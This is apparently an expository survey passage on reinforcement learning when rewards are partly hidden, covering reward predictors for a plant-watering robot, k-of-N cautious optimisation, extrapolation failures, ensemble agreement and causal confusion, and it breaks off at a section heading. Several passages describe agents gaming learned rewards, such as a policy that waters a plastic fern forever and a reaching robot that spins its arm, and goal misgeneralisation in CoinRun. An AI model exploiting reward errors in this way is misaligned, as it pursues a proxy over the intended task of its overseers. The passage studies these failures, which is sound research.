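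The solar-powered robot in the five-cell corridor never sees the reward for entering cell 3, so whether its task is solvable depends on what the designer knows about that reward. Going right from cell 2 is the better choice only if the reward is above −0.97. If the designer knows that the reward lies between −4 and −1, going left from cell 2 is always best, and the task is solvable. If the reward could be anything from −4 to 7, the task is unsolvable. Kazemipour and colleagues use a simpler rule and call a task unsolvable whenever even one reward can never be seen.

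Most unsolvable tasks aren't hopeless. In the example with the snake, the gold and the unknown third direction, walking to the snake is worse than walking to the gold whatever the third direction holds. For such tasks, Kazemipour and colleagues recommend the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward the agent can never see has its lowest possible value. Under this policy, the agent takes the gold. They also give an exploration algorithm that provably finds this policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

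This rule is safe, but it can keep the robot from doing useful work. The lowest reward in the watering task is −1. If every action in the right half of the room counted as −1, the robot would leave that half by the shortest route and never return, and the plants there would dry out.

### When a table of rewards is enough

The simplest reward predictor is a table with one entry for each pair of an environment state and an action. Each entry is the average of all the rewards the agent has seen for that pair, and Q-learning uses the entry in its updates whether or not the current reward is visible. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list four conditions under which this method provably leads to the optimal policy:

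1. The states and actions are few enough to list in a table.
2. An agent that explores forever visits every combination of environment state and monitor state infinitely often.
3. For every environment state and action, the agent has some chance of seeing the reward.
4. The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or nothing.

Conditions 2 and 3 guarantee that the agent collects unlimited labels for every entry. Condition 4 makes each entry's average label approach the true expected reward. Once the table is accurate, the updates match those of ordinary Q-learning with every reward visible, which converges to the optimal policy if the agent explores enough and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

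The half-sensored room violates condition 3, so the table's entries for the right half would stay at their starting values.

The watering task is also far too large for a table. Mohammedalamen and Bowling calculate that it has more than 10²¹ states, because the robot and the eight plants can be anywhere on the grid and each plant has three levels of dryness. So they replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar states similar predictions.

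The network's input is an eleven-by-eleven window of cells centred on the robot. Six numbers describe each cell: one marks the robot, three encode the type of plant, one gives its dryness and one marks walls. A second network of the same design learns the Q-values from the predicted reward on every step, even where the true reward is visible. The two networks train at the same time. An episode lasts 100 steps and starts with every plant fully dry and in a random place.

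### Paying to see the reward

In the first of four experiments, the robot could see its reward on any step for a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to water the plants and never use this option, but the robot has to use it for a while to find out what its rewards are.

The agent with a reward predictor soon stopped asking, and its total reward came close to the best achievable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared it with discarding unlabelled steps and with counting their rewards as zero, tuning each method separately. They scored each method by the area under its training curve, which reflects how much reward the agent collects throughout training. At its best settings, the predictor scored 20.0, compared with 14.3 for counting rewards as zero and −0.9 for discarding steps.

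The paper reports that the agent using zeros kept asking all the time, while the agent that discarded steps asked only when watering. This is the reverse of the result in the earlier three-by-three grids, and it fits the scores badly. Asking on all 100 steps adds up to about 12.7 in discounted penalties, so the agent that always asks should have the lowest score. The paper may have swapped the two descriptions. Either way, both agents kept incurring penalties for information that the predictor made unnecessary.

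This task meets condition 3, since the robot can ask for its reward anywhere. The predictor only has to generalise between states that all have some chance of being labelled.

### Labels in the left half only

The second experiment used the half-sensored room, where the robot cannot ask for the reward. The predictor trained only on steps from the left half, while the Q-network also received a signal for which half the robot was in.

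The robot learned to water plants properly in both the left and right halves, and it earned nearly equal rewards in each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small gap to the walls, which make some views on the right unlike any on the left.

The predictor's average squared error on unlabelled steps, divided by its average squared error on labelled steps, measures how well it generalises. A ratio near 1 means the predictor is about as accurate on unlabelled steps as on labelled ones, and a much larger ratio means it has generalised wrongly to unlabelled states. In this experiment, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013.

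The baselines did worse here too. When missing rewards were counted as zero, the robot watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. When unlabelled steps were discarded, it watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near walls. It could water some plants on the right without a reward predictor because the Q-network also generalises and can apply the value it learned for watering to other parts of the room.

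This task is unsolvable by the definition above, yet the robot found a nearly optimal policy. It could do so because, of all the reward functions that fit the labels, the network learned one in which a plant's position makes no difference, which is how the researchers had built the room. The input layout helped, because in a window centred on the robot, a dry plant underneath the robot looks much the same on either side of the room.

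### Cacti in the unlabelled half

In the third experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four plants in the left half, and four plants and four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus earned a reward of −1. The robot saw plant type as three numbers, [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus.

The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The predictor's error on ordinary plants fell close to zero in both halves, but its error on cacti stayed high throughout training. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation.

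A simplified calculation shows why the different appearance didn't help. The three numbers, c₁, c₂ and c₃, are all zero for bare floor. Watering bare floor earns −0.2, and watering a dry plant earns +1. The table compares three possible rules for the reward for watering a dry object.

| Rule | Floor | Plant | Cactus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 + 1.2c₁ | −0.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 + 1.2c₂ | −0.2 | +1 | +1 |
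| −0.2 + 1.2c₁ − 0.8c₃ | −0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| True reward | −0.2 | +1 | −1 |

All three rules fit the labels from the left half perfectly. A robot using the rule based on c₂ waters cacti, and a robot using either of the others leaves them alone. A network's design, its random starting weights and the way it trains determine which rule it ends up close to. The labels don't affect this, because no labelled step has the robot watering a cactus.

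The reported error ratio for this experiment is 2.05 × 10⁹, with a margin of 6.83 × 10¹³. The margin is more than 30,000 times the ratio, so the exact figure means little. The ratio is so large mainly because its denominator, the error on labelled steps, is almost zero. It also keeps growing as the predictor improves on the left, even if the predictor's treatment of cacti doesn't change. The watering itself and the persistent error on cacti are better evidence of failure.

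### Why the labels can't predict success

In both experiments, the predictor applied what it had learned about objects on the left to objects on the right that shared some of their features. This worked well in the half-room because the plants on the right had the same rewards as those on the left, but badly with the cacti because their rewards were the opposite.

The error on labelled steps was close to zero in both cases. Testing the predictor on held-out labelled steps, the usual check, would therefore have given the same reassuring result both times.

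Appearance isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose the plants on the right were plastic but had the same three numbers as real ones. The robot's records could be identical to those from the half-room experiment, in which case it would learn the same predictor, but every watering on the right would be a mistake. If the cacti had needed water as much as the plants did, the robot would have been right to water them even though they looked different.

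However, the robot did visit the cacti, so someone could find those steps in its records and label a few of the waterings by hand. One label of −1 would eliminate the rule based on c₂.

### How k-of-N optimisation works

If several reward predictors fit the labels equally well, an agent can train many of them and be cautious where they disagree. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduced the k-of-N method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. The method reduces the risk of a very bad result, but the average result is lower.

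Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted the method to hidden rewards:

1. Train 500 reward predictors on the labelled steps, each from different random starting weights.
2. Draw N of them at random, here N = 10.
3. For each state and action, average the k lowest of the N predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 rounds with new draws, and average the results.
5. Train the policy on these averages as if they were the rewards.

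For example, suppose ten predictors estimate the reward for watering an unfamiliar plant as −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With k = 10, the result is the ordinary average, 0.36, so watering looks worthwhile. The result is −0.18 with k = 5 and −0.9 with k = 1, so in both cases the robot leaves the plant alone. For a familiar plant, all ten predictors might give values between 0.98 and 1.02. The result is close to 1 for any k, and the robot keeps watering.

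A smaller ratio of k to N makes the policy more cautious. If N grows while the ratio stays fixed, the method approximates conditional value at risk, a standard finance measure of the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. The 1-of-10 policy is based on roughly the worst 10%.

In step 3, the original method instead ranks the N reward functions by how much the current policy would earn under each, then improves the policy slightly for the k worst. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that this amounts to a game between two players with opposite interests, so counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm for such games, can solve it. At each state, the algorithm calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current policy, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more.

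In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) combined this method with an ensemble of neural networks. They proved that after T rounds, the best policy found so far falls short of the ideal k-of-N policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes that every predictor in the ensemble shares, because the ideal k-of-N policy makes them too. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the transition function exactly and is uncertain only about rewards.

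### Caution with clothes and cars

In one test, an agent saw an image of a handwritten digit and chose among eleven actions. Naming the right digit earned a reward of 1, naming a wrong one earned 0, and the eleventh action, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers trained 2,000 predictors on digits, then showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which it had never received a reward.

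With a single predictor, the agent asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy asked on 89% of them when the researchers computed a separate policy for each picture, but on only 29% when they computed one policy for all 10,000 pictures. The joint version uses the predictor with the worst total over all the pictures, which may still give optimistic predictions for many of them. On ordinary digits, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help at most 2% of the time, so it made few unnecessary requests.

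The agent's caution also depended on what the predictors had learned. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, predictors trained on only 1% of the digits hadn't learned that asking for help reliably gives a reward of 0.25, so lowering k no longer made the agent ask more often.

Another test used a simulated car that earned a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and lost twice its speed for driving over an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but the researchers then put them on the road. Policies based on the average of the predictors almost always drove at full speed, while more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, some of the predictors had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the cautious policies gave weight to those predictors.

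The car never visited these states during training, but it could still plan in them because the researchers supplied the transition function.

### Novel plants in the botanical garden

In the last of the four watering experiments, the left half held four plants and four cacti, so the robot could see the rewards for watering either kind. The right half held four plants, four cacti and four novel plants. Each novel plant's type was one of the five remaining combinations of three zeros and ones. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind per episode, averaged over 30 runs.

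| Plant | One predictor | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one predictor, the robot watered the type [1, 0, 0] about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this type looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, [0, 1, 1].

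A linear rule like those in the cactus example supports this explanation. Many such rules give +1 for a dry plant, −1 for a cactus and −0.2 for the floor. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights predicts 0.87 for [1, 0, 0], 0.07 for [1, 1, 1], −0.07 for both [0, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 1], and −1.13 for [0, 0, 1]. Although a neural network isn't a linear rule, this rule correctly gives positive predictions only for the two types that the robot watered most.

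The cautious policies cut the watering of [1, 0, 0] from 4.01 times per episode to 0.82 and 0.75. They watered ordinary plants more often than the robot with one predictor did, so the drop didn't come from watering less in general.

Most of the reduction came from using many predictors, not from pessimism. The 10-of-10 policy, which takes the plain average of all ten predictions, lowered the watering of [1, 0, 0] from 4.01 to 1.23, which is 85% of the total fall to 0.75. Moving from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reduced it by a further 39%, while the watering of ordinary plants fell by about 12%. So pessimism had a selective effect, but a much smaller one than a comparison with a single predictor suggests.

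The figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Such a wide interval suggests that the policy watered this type extremely often in a few runs and hardly at all in many others. The interval for the 10-of-10 policy was much narrower, from 1.10 to 1.37, so an ensemble also protects against unlucky starting weights.

The predictors disagreed more about novel types than about watering plants and cacti, as they should. But wide disagreement did not always mean danger. The estimates for type [0, 0, 1] were widely spread, yet the robot never watered it, even with a single predictor.

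### Limits of the evidence

The experiment measured how often the robot watered the novel plants, not how much reward it got for watering them. The results therefore show that the cautious policies avoided these plants more often, but not that they performed better, because the robot could lose reward by avoiding a plant that needed water.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tested k-of-N optimisation only in the botanical garden, where the robot had labels for cacti. It is unknown whether the method would have kept the robot away from cacti in the third experiment, where a single predictor failed. That depends on how many predictors would have resembled the rule based on c₂. If nearly all did, even the lowest of ten predictions would usually have favoured watering.

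Longer training reduced performance in some cases. When the robot could accept a penalty to see its rewards, its performance declined after about 6 million steps, and it started asking to see them again. In the half-room, rewards fell on both sides after 5 to 7 million steps. The researchers suspect that the networks gradually lose their ability to learn, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

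All four experiments used a ten-by-ten grid, a truthful monitor and a single learning algorithm. The researchers kept the setting simple to isolate the effects of generalisation. Three clean numbers identified each kind of plant, whereas a robot with a camera would have to work out which details of an image matter. The ensemble took about 83 hours of GPU time for this small task.

In all four experiments, the robot could walk around the whole room, so none of them tested an unvisited place like the conservatory.

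## Why predictions become unreliable far from labelled states

The watering robot's predictor failed on cacti because several reward rules fitted all of its labels and differed only in states without labels. Researchers call this problem underdetermination. In those states, the learner's built-in biases, including those that come from the choice of inputs, determine the prediction.

### Two curves that fit the same data

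The problem appears even with a single input variable. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine curve with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The researchers trained two networks of the same design on points from the sine curve between −π and π. One network received x as input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% within the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. Testing only within the training range would not have revealed this difference.

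The second network did well because its inputs built in the assumption that the curve repeats. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the same network would have had an error of 99.8%. The first network followed neither curve outside the training range.

These training points had no noise, so in principle they were enough to distinguish the two curves. Noisy labels may not be. Suppose two candidate reward rules differ by ε (root mean square) over the labelled region, and n labels have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method of choosing between the rules can be right, whichever rule is true, with a probability above

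Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 labels, the limit is 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It applies to cross-validation and to every other test that uses only these labels.

Labels from just outside the region can be far more informative than labels from inside it. Suppose the gap between the two rules' predictions grows by 0.1 for every unit of distance beyond the boundary. Then 25 labels spread evenly over the first unit are enough to pick the right rule 93% of the time, while matching that accuracy with labels from inside the region would take more than 800. The watering robot can't collect labels outside the region, because its sensors reach only to the middle of the room.

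### The error bound for a linear predictor

For a linear predictor, one can calculate how tightly the labels constrain the prediction in each state. Let φ(s, a) be a list of d numbers, called features, that describes a state and action. Assume that the reward is φᵀθ plus noise, where θ is an unknown list of weights. The predictor chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (r − φᵀθ)² + ν · ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the labelled steps. The second term pulls the weights towards zero, which decides between weights that fit the labels equally well. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

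θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ · Σ φr, where Λ = νI + Σ φφᵀ

The matrix Λ records how much labelled data there is in each direction of feature space. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an earlier theorem which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ α

This limits the error in the weights, and the error in a prediction follows from it. The prediction error at φ is φᵀ(θ − θ̂), which equals the inner product of Λ^(−1/2)φ and Λ^(1/2)(θ − θ̂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The first length is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and the second is at most α, so

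|φᵀθ − φᵀθ̂| ≤ α · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The factor α is the same for every state. The square root, the confidence width, shows how the uncertainty varies between states.

Suppose there are two features, ν = 1, and all 100 labels are at φ = (1, 0). Then Λ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the widths are:

- at (1, 0): √(1/101) ≈ 0.10
- at (0.6, 0.8): √(0.36/101 + 0.64) ≈ 0.80
- at (0, 1): √1 = 1

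The table shows how further labels would change them.

| Labels | Width at (1, 0) | Width at (0.6, 0.8) | Width at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 at (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Adding 9,900 labels at the familiar state barely improves predictions for the other two states, while adding one label at (0, 1) improves predictions for both.

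A width of 1 at (0, 1) means the labels contain no information about that state. The predicted reward there is 0 whatever the labels were, because only the pull towards zero affects the second weight. If all 100 labels were 1, the predictor would give 0.99 at (1, 0) and 0.59 at (0.6, 0.8). The true reward at (0.6, 0.8) also depends on the second weight, which the labels provide no information about.

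Hu and colleagues set α = √ν + r_max · √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + n/(νd))), where r_max is the largest possible reward and n is the number of labels. With r_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, α is about 4.7 for the first row of the table. The error is then guaranteed to be at most 0.47 at (1, 0) and at most 4.7 at (0, 1). The bound at (0, 1) rules out no possible reward, because rewards are no larger than 1.

### What "far" means

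The width measures distance in feature space, not in the room. If the features describe only the plant, two dry plants at opposite ends of the room have the same width, and one label informs the prediction for both. A cactus can be far from a labelled plant in feature space even when it stands next to it. If the designer adds the robot's position to the features, the two dry plants also become farther apart in feature space.

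The choice of features therefore determines which states count as far from the labels. The bound also holds only if the reward is a linear function of those features. If a plastic plant has the same features as a living one, its width is just as small, but its predicted reward is wrong.

### Why unlabelled steps don't narrow the width

Only labelled steps enter Λ, so if the robot records a million unlabelled steps at (0, 1), the width there is still 1. Unlabelled steps reduce only the uncertainty about transitions, as in the earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues explain that with unlimited unlabelled data, the task reduces to a linear bandit, a simpler problem in which the learner knows where its choices lead and is uncertain only about their rewards.

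The calculation above keeps the features fixed, so it does not contradict semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data to improve predictions. Semi-supervised methods either change the features or assume that similar states have similar rewards.

For example, suppose the second feature measures how dim the camera image is. If consistency training leads a network to ignore brightness, the states whose features were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) will have nearly the same features, and the width at the second state will fall from 0.80 to about 0.10. If brightness does affect the reward, the new width is too narrow.

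Similarity can be ambiguous. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Among the unfamiliar objects it later encounters, a dish scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, a toothbrush has the most similar name, and modelling clay serves the same purpose. The robot should pack the clay if the person wanted art supplies, but not if they wanted only painting supplies. More unlabelled pictures of the objects wouldn't show which the person wanted.

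### How neural networks extrapolate

A linear predictor applies the same linear function to every state. A neural network can fit more complicated patterns in the labelled data, but its predictions often follow a simpler pattern outside that data.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that outside the training range, predictions quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in networks of many other sizes.

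As a result, these networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training or took only negative values.

Rewards often curve in ways that the labelled data don't show. Suppose a plant benefits from up to a litre of water and suffers from more. If the labels stop at half a litre, the network is trained only on rewards that increase with the amount of water. If it extends that trend in a straight line, it will predict an even higher reward for two litres.

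The network's predictions also look just as definite for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), no data exist outside the training range to create further boundaries between regions, so the outermost regions extend indefinitely. The network performs the same kind of calculation on both kinds of input.

The pattern is often different for images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects. Predictions tended to drift towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for squared error is the average label.

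According to Kang and colleagues, this drift occurs because unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned weights less well. Their signals therefore shrink from layer to layer until constants stored in the network dominate the output. The researchers also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead a network.

The two patterns are compatible because Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards in a fixed direction, which makes the signal larger, while Kang and colleagues changed images in ways that weakened it.

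Predictions that drift towards the average reward make a system cautious only if acting earns less on average than holding back. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming an image's class correctly, −4 for naming it incorrectly and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is −3.5, so a network abstains when its predictions have drifted to the averages. If nearly all of a watering robot's labelled waterings earned +1, the same drift would lead it to predict a high reward for watering any unfamiliar object.

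### Why ensembles can agree and be wrong

Either pattern can affect every member of an ensemble in the same way. If all the members drift towards the same average label, their predictions agree however wrong they are. More generally, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. It reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members respond to it differently.

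In the two-feature example, the disagreement measures how much a prediction depends on the weight that the labels don't determine. Suppose an ensemble of linear predictors trains on the 100 labels at (1, 0), this time with no noise and no pull towards zero. Training adjusts each member's first weight until it fits the labels. It never changes the second weight, because the second feature is zero in all the training data, so each member keeps its random starting value for that weight. If these starting values have standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the members' predictions is 0 at (1, 0), 0.8s at (0.6, 0.8) and s at (0, 1).

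The disagreement ranks the three states correctly, but its size depends on s, a training setting unrelated to the rewards. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that, in general, the variance of the predictions at an input x is s²‖Px‖², where P keeps only the part of x that lies in directions without labels. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 training examples, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

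Disagreement can also vanish while the uncertainty remains. Young considers a problem with two regions, A and B, where a hidden coin toss determines the labels in B but not in A. All the training labels come from A, so they give no information about the toss, however many there are. If labels in B had no noise, a single one would reveal the result.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a version in which 10% of the labels in B were wrong. The best prediction for B is 50%, and every network converged to it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the uncertainty that labels from B could remove stayed at 0.368. An engineer who relied on the networks' agreement would wrongly conclude that further labels weren't needed. Checking whether the probabilities match observed frequencies wouldn't expose the problem, because 50% is correct on average.

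This example also shows that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, needs to specify which data, since only labels from B reduce the uncertainty about B. Young proves that in such cases further labels from A never reduce that uncertainty and can increase it.

Large networks may also agree because they often share their early training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward predictors for each of several language tasks. They first trained five networks on general text with different random seeds, then trained five reward predictors from each network on human judgements. The 25 predictors were almost equally accurate on familiar test data. For summaries, the largest predictors averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

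When one predictor picked the output it scored highest from many candidates, predictors with a different first training stage gave its picks much lower scores, but those with the same first stage still overrated them. Varying only the second stage therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. Ensembles that varied the first stage performed better than those that varied only the second, and both kinds usually beat a single predictor.

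All the reward predictors in the ensemble shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human data for an assistant, but about half of the answers from a language model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on the ensemble's rewards. Each predictor had associated lists with good answers, so the predictors didn't disagree about outputs unlike anything in the labelled data. The researchers suggest that all the predictors extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

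Networks that predict things other than rewards show similar results. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts an agent's next observation. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the agent followed its usual policy and 0.027 when it acted at random, so disagreement was almost useless for ranking errors in the second case. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensemble members agreed closely even on shifted inputs where their errors grew.

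### Cues that merely accompany the reward

A predictor can also go wrong through causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanies the reward without causing it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

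For each task, the researchers generated 52,326 pairwise comparisons of recorded runs, marking the run that earned more true reward as better. They trained a predictor on these comparisons and then trained a robot on the predicted rewards.

| Task | Predictor's test accuracy | Success with predicted rewards | Success with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
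| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recorded runs of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the predictor learned to use the signed difference, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In front of the mouth, a smaller difference is better under both rules. Behind the head, the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the predictor rated moving the spoon there above feeding the person.

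The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recorded runs, and the predictor extended this weak correlation to speeds far above any in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the predictor's inputs, which don't affect the true reward, the robot performed much better. This didn't work for the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the predictor needs.

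Leaving out a relevant input also caused failures. When the feeding predictor had no information about the food, it rewarded bringing the spoon to the mouth even if the food had fallen off, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true rewards, so those observations were enough to do the task but not to work out the reward.

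Test accuracy was a poor guide to these failures. Some predictors with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far the predicted rewards were from the true ones. Predictors trained on noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than predictors trained on perfect comparisons over the states in the training data, but further from it over the states that the robots reached when they trained on the predictions.

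*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which a robot sorts boxes. In the training comparisons, a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The person cares about size, but a predictor that uses colour also fits every comparison. It may then choose wrongly between a large blue box and a small red one.

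The confidence width reveals this gap. Suppose one feature is positive for large boxes and negative for small ones, and another is positive for red boxes and negative for blue ones. All the labelled boxes lie along one diagonal of the feature space, and the two new boxes lie along the other. This is the earlier example rotated by 45 degrees. With feature vectors of length 1 and 100 labels, the width is 0.10 for the familiar boxes and 1 for the new ones, even though the robot has seen both sizes and both colours.

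The labels alone don't show which feature matters, so Hwang and colleagues asked people for a short reason with each comparison, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method attributes the preference to the part of the representation that matches the reason. When the accompanying cues changed, its predictions were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the comparison methods.

An agent can make the same mistake even with perfect rewards. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that it can arise when training rarely includes situations where the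 two goals require different behaviour, because a policy with the wrong goal then loses almost no reward. A better reward predictor would not correct this error, because the fault is in the policy.

### What can be detected without new labels

Three causes of error call for different checks:

- Too few labels: the labelled data include similar states, but not enough of them to average out the noise.
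- Shifted states: the predictor receives inputs unlike those in the labelled data, although the relation between features and reward is the same.
- A changed relation: a cue that went with high reward in the labelled data no longer does.

The first is the easiest to detect. An engineer can compute the confidence width using only the features of the labelled steps and of the state in question, and can estimate the typical error by setting aside some existing labels for testing. More labels of the same kind will fix the problem.

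Researchers can also detect shifts between states that the agent has visited, because the inputs from those states are recorded. Kang and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones. A score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), several reward predictors for robots failed badly under such shifts, when the researchers moved the objects, changed the camera's viewpoint or introduced new objects.

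Detecting a shift in the inputs doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. A classifier could distinguish dim images from bright ones even if the predictor handled both correctly. The classifier also can't determine whether an unfamiliar plant needs water.

A changed relation is sometimes visible in the inputs. The large blue box and the small red one are new combinations, so the width or a classifier can flag them before anyone labels them. The flag shows where the prediction depends on an untested assumption, but not whether size or colour affects the reward.

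Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, found a related signal in human demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, any weight on distance from the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a policy either did or didn't try to control that feature. Wide variation suggests that the demonstrations contain little information about the feature's weight. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot asks the person, because only an answer or another demonstration can show which is true.

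If the relation between inputs and rewards changes while the inputs stay the same, no check on the inputs can detect the change. Suppose the owner decides to let the plants dry out before winter. The robot sees the same dry plants, and its predictor still predicts a reward of +1 with the same confidence. Someone has to supply a new label or tell the robot about the change.

Unvisited states such as the conservatory are even harder, because they have no recorded features to put into the formula for the width, and the robot's policy there may be arbitrary.

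Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the cost of this ignorance. Suppose an agent acts perfectly in every situation it has visited and arbitrarily elsewhere. Its loss compared with the best policy is at most

p · V_max / (1 − γ)

where V_max is the highest possible value and p is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in unvisited situations. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches V_max when p is only 1%, so it no longer rules out losing everything. This is a worst case, but it is possible because a single wrong step in an unfamiliar place can affect all the rewards that follow.

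## How policy optimisation exploits prediction errors

Engineers usually judge a reward predictor by its average error on held-out labelled steps. This average weights each state by how often it appears in the labelled data. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward visits states in different proportions. It goes where the predicted reward is highest, including states where the prediction is too high.

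Suppose the watering robot's home contains a plastic fern that always looks dry. Watering it earns −1, but the predictor gives +1 and is exactly right about all other rewards. If one labelled step in 100,000 shows the robot watering the fern, the predictor's average absolute error is 0.00002. Watering a living plant stops earning reward once the plant is wet, but the fern never looks wet, so the policy with the highest predicted reward waters the fern forever. With γ = 0.99 and the robot already at the fern, this policy has a predicted value of 100 and a true value of −100.

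### Choosing the highest estimate

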